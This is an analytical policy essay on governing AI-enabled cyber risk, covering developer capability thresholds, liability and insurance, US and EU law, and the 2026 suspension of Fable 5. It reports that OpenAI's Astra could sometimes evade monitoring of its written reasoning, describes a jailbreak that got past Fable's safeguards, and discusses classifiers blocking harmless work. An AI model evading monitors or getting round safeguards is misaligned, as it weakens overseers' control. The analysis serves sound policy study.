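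Anthropic has since changed which requests it blocks without announcing any new threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, reports that the public model may now search source code for vulnerabilities, which belongs to the least risky of the three kinds of request. Because the new model was better at hacking, the company also chose what it called a "wider safety margin" and continued to block some harmless work.

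### Rating GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI's decision about Astra followed a published threshold much more closely. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it worked as an agent.

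OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It delayed one large training run until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

The evidence came from benchmarks and expert tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included material from the test, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws in Chrome. On that version, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. In attacks guided by experts, Astra wrote an exploit that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

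The definition of Critical requires exploits for "many" well-protected systems, while OpenAI's announcement describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI still rated the model Critical. It had also acted in August on the possibility that Astra was Critical, as a cautious company would when tests are incomplete.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", so the rating did not determine when the model could be released. OpenAI has not published a figure for the remaining risk or for how low that risk must be. Its evidence was mostly about the safeguards themselves, such as the 91.5% refusal rate in jailbreak tests.

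OpenAI wanted many people to benefit from Astra and defenders to find flaws before attackers did. It initially let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would cause more inconvenience than it ultimately intended and might interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence, but did not estimate how often.

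Monitoring of Astra's written reasoning had become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade this monitoring when instructed to do so. OpenAI considered Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and released it with additional monitoring. Such evasion mainly concerns harm that a model might do on its own, but the Critical rating requires safeguards against both that and misuse.

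### Choices for open-weight developers

Developers that publish weights give up account checks and server-side filters, but they can still choose when to publish and what to teach the model.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. In the earlier example of $6 billion of harm a year, each week of delay would prevent about $115 million of harm if attackers had no substitute. The delay would be worth more if defenders used the time to repair software, and less if a similar open model was already available.

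Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. AISI still found the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5.

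Leaving material out of training has an advantage over a filter, because every copy of the weights then lacks that knowledge. Attackers can try to put it back by training the model further, but this takes data, computing power and skill. Leaving the material out can make the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks too. Moonshot's result suggests that removing the most obvious material does not remove much of the ability, perhaps because a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was removed.

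### Whether thresholds work

Astra is the best evidence in favour of capability thresholds. OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, long before it had a model near the Critical level. When the test results came in, the company told the public within a day and paused some of its work. Nobody had to estimate the damage first, and outsiders could compare the evidence with the published definition. Without that definition, the company could more easily have decided in August that the results were not serious enough to justify a delay.

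However, thresholds are harder to check than this suggests. Anthropic admits in its system card for Mythos Preview that its judgements of the model's abilities increasingly rest on subjective impressions, because the model gets top scores on so many tests. A model's failure on a test also proves little if the tester could have tried harder, as the later success on Cooling Tower shows.

The thresholds are also partly arbitrary. Like speed limits, they can still be useful if everyone has the same ones, but each AI company sets its own. Insurance Journal quotes Anthropic's warning that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to. That sounds close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, yet Anthropic placed Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, in its lower tier. A reader could not tell from the two ratings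 alone how far apart Mythos 5 and Astra were.

Self-assessment adds to the problem because the company that writes the definition also runs many of the tests, interprets the results and earns money from the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. External tests such as AISI's make it harder to hide a dangerous ability, but AISI did not decide whether Anthropic could release Fable 5. A government order against Fable 5 later showed that officials could disagree with the company's judgement.

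Competition can weaken companies' own safety rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development.

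This is the reasoning of the five developers who each add nothing, except that Anthropic must document it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with those rivals. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve the Risk Report. Anthropic still promises to delay some models if it has a clear lead or if its rivals have strong safety measures. But those promises apply only to models that can automate AI research, so a model that is very good at hacking but can't automate AI research would not trigger them.

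Anthropic and OpenAI both showed caution in 2026 despite competition. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public although no rule required it, and OpenAI accepted delays to Astra. But capability thresholds were a poor guide to whether the companies would release these models. Anthropic's main policy allowed it to release Mythos Preview, while OpenAI released Astra after the model had crossed the company's highest threshold, less than four weeks after announcing that it might have done so. The companies' confidence in their safeguards explains these decisions better than the models' abilities do, since Anthropic thought its safeguards were too weak in April and OpenAI thought its own were strong enough in September.

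A threshold for safeguards would therefore be at least as useful as one for abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* makes the related criticism that existing frameworks specify what developers must do as models improve but include little about who may use the resulting abilities. A company could state in advance which users may have which abilities, how often it would tolerate attackers getting past its safeguards, and how much harm it would accept if they did.

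The last of these is a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, but think regulators are the most legitimate people to set them, because the public bears the risk. They would use risk estimates to inform decisions, without basing any decision on a single number. For instance, a regulator could ask OpenAI to estimate how much misuse would get past its safeguards for Astra, then ask whether the benefits outweighed the harm from that misuse.

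## Liability and insurance as a price on misuse

A regulator who sets a risk threshold must decide how much harm is too much and then find out how much harm a model would do. In theory, liability spares the regulator both tasks, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm its release adds has its own reason to weigh that harm. The maker of the faulty keypad would spend $40,000 on a better design if it expected courts to charge it for the tenants' $140,000 in losses, and no official would have to know either figure. The manufacturer still needs a rough idea of the odds, but it knows the product well and pays if it misjudges them.

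*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongful harm, America's current default for governing frontier AI. Someone who sues a developer usually has to prove *negligence*, that is, that the developer took less care than a reasonable one would. A careful developer owes nothing for any remaining harm, so it can ignore that harm when deciding whether to release a model at all. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine. He compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, both of which can injure neighbours despite every precaution.

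### Four conditions and a hospital

Suppose a hobbyist retrains an open-weight model to stop it refusing requests and posts the result online. A criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network and encrypt the records, which costs the hospital $20 million. The original model's developer will bear that cost only if the hospital can prove what caused the loss, identify a defendant, persuade a court to hold the developer liable despite the criminal's role, and collect the money.

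Causation is hard to prove because a model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any provider. Even if the police seize the computer, the developer can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another model. Courts have dealt with similar defenses. When two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down, judges generally hold both culprits liable. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, although she could not tell whose pills they were. The court divided the damages by market share, much as the Shapley value divides harm among developers. But unlike the pills, which were interchangeable, models differ in what they let an attacker do.

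The hospital may never learn who the attacker and the hobbyist are, so the developer may be the only party it can sue. Lawyers dispute whether software is a product. Even if it is, traditional product liability covers products that reach the user without substantial change, and the hobbyist changed this one. The hospital can answer that the change was predictable, since OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes as a test before publishing it. If the developer is in another country, the hospital may win its case and still struggle to collect. A leading developer could easily afford $20 million, but a university group that published a model might not.

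The criminal's decision to misuse a model is another obstacle to holding its developer liable. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a *superseding cause*, which relieves earlier parties of responsibility, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes and had let security lapse. A developer that has measured its model's hacking ability can hardly call hacking unforeseeable. That could reward developers for not testing, unless courts also treat the failure to test as negligence. Legislatures can also limit liability, as Congress did in 2005 when it shielded gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns.

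| What the hospital needs | Altered open-weight model | Model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of cause | No provider has a record | The developer's logs may show the attack |
| A defendant | The developer can blame the hobbyist | The developer controlled the model throughout |
| Enough assets | Anything from a student to a large company | Usually a large company |
| A court that looks past the criminal | The developer could not have stopped the attack once it began | The developer could have detected and blocked it |

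Developers that keep the most control over their models therefore face the most liability. A developer could reduce its legal exposure by publishing a model's weights, even if that did more harm than keeping control of it.

Economists usually want to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reviews research which finds that this tends to be the developer. In this case it might be the hospital. If the hospital had ignored a patch for a year, it could have avoided the loss for very little, and many courts would reduce the damages it could recover for that reason.

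### Defendants too poor to pay

Even a perfect court cannot collect more than the defendant has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so it has 1% of that, or $100 million, at stake. In general, a firm with assets *A* and a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* expects to pay

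*p* × min(*A*, *L*).

Such a firm takes too many risks and spends too little on safety. A safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster would be worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the firm. One that left the chance at 1% but cut the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion would be worth $800 million to society and nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way.

Negligence rules can sometimes do better here than strict liability. If courts regard the first safeguard as reasonable care, a firm that installs it owes nothing and saves the full $100 million. The firm would then buy the safeguard for $80 million, which it would not do under strict liability. If the safeguard cost $300 million, the firm would not buy it under either rule, although society would still gain if it did.

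Shavell (2005) examines two remedies, requiring firms to hold a minimum of assets and requiring them to buy insurance. Requiring every developer to hold $100 billion in assets would exclude nearly all of them, including many whose models do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance lets smaller firms take part, and an insurer that knew the odds would charge this developer about $1 billion a year. But the premium encourages safety only if the insurer can see how careful each firm is. Otherwise, it will charge careful and careless firms the same. According to Harvard (2026), Weil's current proposal includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer would need more cover as it approached something like a capability threshold.

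A few developers are now rich enough to cover some losses of this size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. That would cover the $100 billion loss, but not the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti treat as a rough upper limit for a worm. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

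### Weil's punitive damages

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that developers could never pay for afterwards. He therefore wants courts to charge developers for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

For the $10 billion firm, ordinary liability leaves $900 million of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the firm's conduct also has a 10% chance of causing a related incident with $50 million of damage. If a court will add $9 billion in punitive damages in that smaller case, the firm's expected payment rises by 0.10 × $9 billion, which equals the missing $900 million. The firm can just afford that award, but if the smaller incident had only a 5% chance, the award would have to be $18 billion, which is more than the firm could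 pay.

An award of $9 billion on top of $50 million is a ratio of 180 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process. Trout (2024) raises this problem in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* and doubts that courts would find enough small incidents with a clear link to the large one. Trout also thinks the awards would be too noisy a signal to make developers more careful.

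Developers might also learn to prevent small incidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of his proposal. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. An attack on one hospital with a model that could also write a worm might justify a large award, while a fraud that used the model to polish an email would justify little or none.

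To set the award, however, the jury has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Specialists' estimates of how likely a leading state is to be willing to release a destructive worm differ more than tenfold, and jurors are unlikely to do better. A court can set damages for the attack on the hospital without an advance estimate because it can count the harm afterwards, but for uninsurable disasters liability still requires an estimate, made by a jury instead of a regulator.

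The jury would also reach its verdict years after the release. American courts set standards of care that vary between states, and they do so one case at a time, so a developer today can't know what a jury will later consider reasonable. Strict liability would remove the question of reasonable care, but the size of the punitive award would be just as uncertain.

Open-weight developers also object that liability could deter releases that do more good than harm. Suppose a model brings the public $5 billion in benefits and adds $1 billion of harm, but earns its developer only $200 million because anyone can use it for free. Society gains $4 billion from the release. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $800 million, so it would keep the model to itself. A subsidy for useful open models could correct this, but someone would have to estimate the benefits. If a model's harm exceeds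 its benefits, liability is meant to discourage its release.

Weil's critics Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung accept liability, but only to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. That argument is much stronger for harms that a developer can pay for and a court can trace than for harms from altered open-weight models.

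### How insurers price cyber risk

Insurance against hacking usually protects the victim. A hospital that buys it pays the premium, so the hospital bears the price of misuse instead of the developer that decides whether to release the model. The hospital's insurer could sue the developer to recover what it paid, but it would need to meet the same four conditions.

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss and adds its expenses and a charge for the money it must keep ready for a bad year. It assesses a hospital's risk from factors such as its size, past claims, backups and whether staff need a second login step. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the attacks are independent and it keeps $20 million available each year, it will run short less than once in 500 years on average.

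Now suppose that half the risk comes from a worm that strikes once in 200 years and hits every clinic. The expected loss is still about $10 million, but a worm year costs $1 billion. Pooling normally works because good and bad luck average out as the insurer adds customers. If each customer's loss has a standard deviation σ, and any two losses have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss across *n* customers is

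σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With no correlation, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With correlation, it never falls below σ√ρ.

| Clinics insured | Standard deviation per clinic, independent attacks | Standard deviation per clinic, half the risk from a worm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $71,000 |
| 1,000 | $3,100 | $70,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $70,000 |

The expected loss per clinic is $10,000 in every row. With the worm, insuring more clinics only increases the total loss in the worst year. Insurers buy their own cover from *reinsurers*, which spread risks around the world. That works for earthquakes, since one in Japan doesn't cause another in Chile, but NotPetya reached companies in many countries within days. A widely available model could link losses in a similar way without a worm, because it would give many attackers the same new ability at once.

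### NotPetya in court

The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya worm hit tens of thousands of its computers. It had all-risk property insurance, which covers any damage the policy does not exclude. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government, and some intelligence agencies had attributed the worm to Russia. A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck. Carrier Management (2023) reported that an appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action.

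More than 30 insurers were involved at the start and eight at the end, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, a few days before New Jersey's supreme court was to hear the case, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2024). The terms are confidential, so although courts had decided who should pay, outsiders still did not know what the loss had cost the insurers more than six years after the attack.

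Insurers responded to the dispute by changing their policy wording. Since March 2023 Lloyd's has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) discusses further changes that insurers proposed after the Merck ruling. These exclusions make ordinary cyber insurance easier to price because they remove some of the rare, very large losses. Victims then bear those losses themselves, and may wait years to learn whether a government launched the attack and therefore whether they are covered.

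### Insurers and AI in 2025 and 2026

Insurance for AI has followed the same course. Older policies often didn't mention AI, so they might cover AI losses that the insurer had never charged for. Insurers call this "silent AI". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, though not catastrophes. But insurers were already preparing to limit that coverage. In 2025 the American insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

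*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that by July 2026 more insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. In November, Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. She also said that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells data to insurers, so she has an interest in showing that they need better data. But if her figure also holds for attacks by criminals using AI, an insurer learns less than it thinks from asking a hospital about its login procedures.

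A few companies do insure against AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance against AI malfunctions through Lloyd's. These policies protect businesses whose own AI tools fail, so they would not cover a hospital's losses if a stranger used a model to attack it.

It is often unclear which policy should pay. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and payment fraud using a faked voice or video. Each involves different policies, but Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the insurer did not identify them. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects the new AI exclusions to lead to disputes. A hospital should check whether an exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI applies only to its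 own AI tools or also to an attacker's, since the second reading could remove much of its ransomware cover.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies must describe their risks before they first sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's filing, dated 26 October 2026, has 93 pages of risk factors. In it, Anthropic warned that people could misuse its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also told investors that a catastrophe might cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", had the capacity to cover. Anthropic added that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

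Risk factors are a poor measure of what a company expects, because lawyers include remote dangers to protect it from shareholders' lawsuits. The warnings Nolan quotes contain no probabilities or amounts. But Anthropic's experience with copyright shows that insurance can fall short on losses far smaller than a catastrophe's. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's policies did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion settlement. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses without limit. A large customer can bargain for such a promise, but the hospital has no contract with Anthropic and can only sue.

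Anthropic also warned investors that it may delay or restrict a model when test results warrant it, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A delay would reduce the next quarter's sales, while misuse would cost shareholders money only if someone sued and won.

### Public backstops

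Governments have stepped in before when private insurers could not cover a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a layered insurance scheme for American nuclear power. Each operator buys private insurance ($500 million per site in 2024). If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do. After a serious accident, operators also cannot avoid liability by arguing that they were not negligent. Insurers paid out about $70 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

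The scheme solves several of the hospital's problems. Victims know whom to claim from, and they don't have to prove who made the mistake. Operators also have a reason to watch one another, since each may have to pay for another's accident. Trout wants to adapt this model to AI, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a version in which developers would have strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, even if someone else was at fault. Misuse differs from accidents, though, and a hospital would still have to prove that the attacker used that developer's model, which is much harder than tracing radiation to a reactor.

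A limit on liability also has the same effect as limited assets. With a $16 billion limit and a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, the whole industry's expected liability is only $160 million. Trout's proposal for uninsurable risks would let the government insure the rest and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The right fee here is 1% of the remaining $84 billion, or $840 million. If the chance were 0.1%, the fee should be $84 million, and at 3%, about $2.5 billion.

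| Arrangement | Developers' expected payment | What someone must estimate beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, firm worth $10 billion | $100 million | Nothing |
| Industry-wide limit of $16 billion | $160 million | Nothing, once the limit is set |
| The same limit plus a government fee | $1 billion | The chance and size of the catastrophe |
| Weil's punitive damages | $1 billion | Nothing, but a jury must later estimate the chance and size |

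When insurers began to exclude terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, Congress required them to offer cover and agreed to pay most of the losses above a certain level. A similar law could restore cover that AI exclusions have removed, which would directly benefit policyholders such as hospitals. But the government charges nothing in advance for its share of the losses, so such a law would give developers no new reason to hold back a dangerous model.

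Nuclear operators accept their obligations because they can't run a reactor without a licence. A government could similarly make insurance a condition of selling access to a powerful model. It would have much less power over a foreign developer that publishes weights, and none over the people who already have copies.

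## Legal damage thresholds and government intervention in releases

Liability, when it works, makes a developer pay after the damage is done. Other laws set duties that apply before a release. Two such laws, in California and New York, define the danger as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither law requires developers to estimate how likely their models are to do that much harm and to hold back any that are too risky.

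### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

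A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside testers and protects its weights. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send a state office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

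The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it sets no limit on risk and doesn't require any assessment to contain a number. A developer with a vague framework therefore has less to comply with than one with a strict framework, although outsiders can at least compare the two.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A model that breaks into a network by itself after a criminal gives it a goal might meet the last condition. A model probably would not meet it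 if it only wrote an exploit and the criminal carried out the attack, even if the damage came to billions of dollars.

The "single incident" requirement excludes even more harm. Anterola and colleagues expected most of the harm from public access to Mythos Preview to come from phishing, simple malware and similar attacks, nearly all of which are individually far too small to meet the threshold. The $20 million attack on a hospital would also fall well short. NotPetya, estimated to have cost about $10 billion, might have met the threshold if a model had carried it out, but that estimate includes lost sales, and the law counts only property damage or loss.

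SB 53 is stricter about the baseline. A developer can disregard the risk from information that the public can already get in similar form from a source such as a textbook, but not if the only other sources are general-purpose AI models, such as a rival's chatbot. For information, then, the five developers can't each use the others' models to argue that they add nothing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban and replaced the original version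 with a text close to California's law.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they operate a model in the state, and must also pay a share of the cost of a new office that will oversee them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims can't sue under the Act, so the hospital would still have to rely on ordinary liability law.

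California's maximum fine is also $1 million per violation, enforced by the state's attorney general, according to CalMatters. Neither state's maximum is close to the harm in the definition, and a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The published documents may matter more than the fines. If a developer ignores its own framework and a customer's network is attacked, a lawyer could use the framework as evidence of what the developer considered reasonable care.

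The state laws also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

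The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model could help with cyberattacks, even if it couldn't carry them out alone.

The code comes closest to requiring developers to estimate the cost of harm. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, either as ranges of percentages and euros or in words such as "moderate". Before a release, they must judge the remaining risk acceptable under criteria they have written themselves.

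| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of harm | Summary of assessments, no number needed | Same as California | Probability and severity, in words or numbers |
| Framework | Published in full, apart from justified redactions | Same as California | Sent to regulators, with a published summary where needed |
| Required outcome | None, beyond following the framework | None, beyond following the framework | Developer must judge the risk acceptable |
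| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power would work on a model that the developer hosts but not on weights that people have already downloaded.

### The order against Fable 5

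The US government had no comparable law when it stopped a release in June 2026. It relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign countries and foreign nationals.

In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved defenders, the US government, AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, citing Axios, reports that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to postpone the release.

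Both versions came out on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government, and an official told Axios that a company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter placing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls. The controls applied to every location outside the United States and to all foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first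 known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it the same day. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law and based on technical facts.

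The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a limited group of American organisations on 26 June. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments, in a letter quoted in the DeepLearning.AI article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company promised the government:

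- earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests;
- quick warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also presents the added restrictions as a response to the government's concerns. The promises are about Anthropic's conduct, and none sets a level of harm above which the government would act again.

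### Whether the bypass justified the shutdown

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If so, the demonstrated behaviour added close to zero harm. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to defend, but its claim is specific enough that anyone with the Amazon report and access to the models can check it.

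The result doesn't settle whether the order was reasonable, because officials could have been worried about the safeguards rather than the particular flaws. Safeguards that fail to stop a harmless request might also fail to stop a dangerous one. Only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, so a full bypass would give anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for approved defenders.

The failure is less worrying if safeguards with no serious hole often have minor ones. Suppose officials had thought there was a 5% chance that Fable's safeguards had a serious hole. If researchers are twice as likely to find a minor hole when there is also a serious one, the Amazon report should have raised that chance to about 10%. If they are equally likely to find a minor hole either way, the chance should have stayed at 5%. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks,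 and it had set the filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had only got past the filters on requests within that margin.

A serious attack would also have been harder to hide than a single answer. In the online commentary *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive points out that evading detection is much harder throughout a long attack on a network, such as the 32 steps of The Last Ones. If each step had an independent 90% chance of passing unnoticed, all 32 would pass only about 3% of the time. A universal jailbreak would work at every step, so this calculation would not apply to it, but nobody had found one.

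The strongest defence of the government is that it had little time and could reverse its decision. mtslive gives officials some benefit of the doubt because they seem to have acted on time-sensitive information from Amazon, a trusted company with more reason to favour Anthropic than to harm it. A short suspension of a served model lets a government learn more before deciding, which is the option value of waiting. If there is a 10% chance of a serious hole, suspending the model for a day is worthwhile if the hole would do more than ten times as much harm in a day as the model does good. Officials who believed they faced a new class of cyber weapon could have expected that much harm.

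But this argument supports a pause only while people are learning something. Anthropic reported on 12 June that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. A government laboratory with the report could presumably have checked this claim within days, but the suspension lasted until 1 July. Anthropic spent some of that time training the new classifier, and it could have kept the old one running in the meantime if officials had accepted its account.

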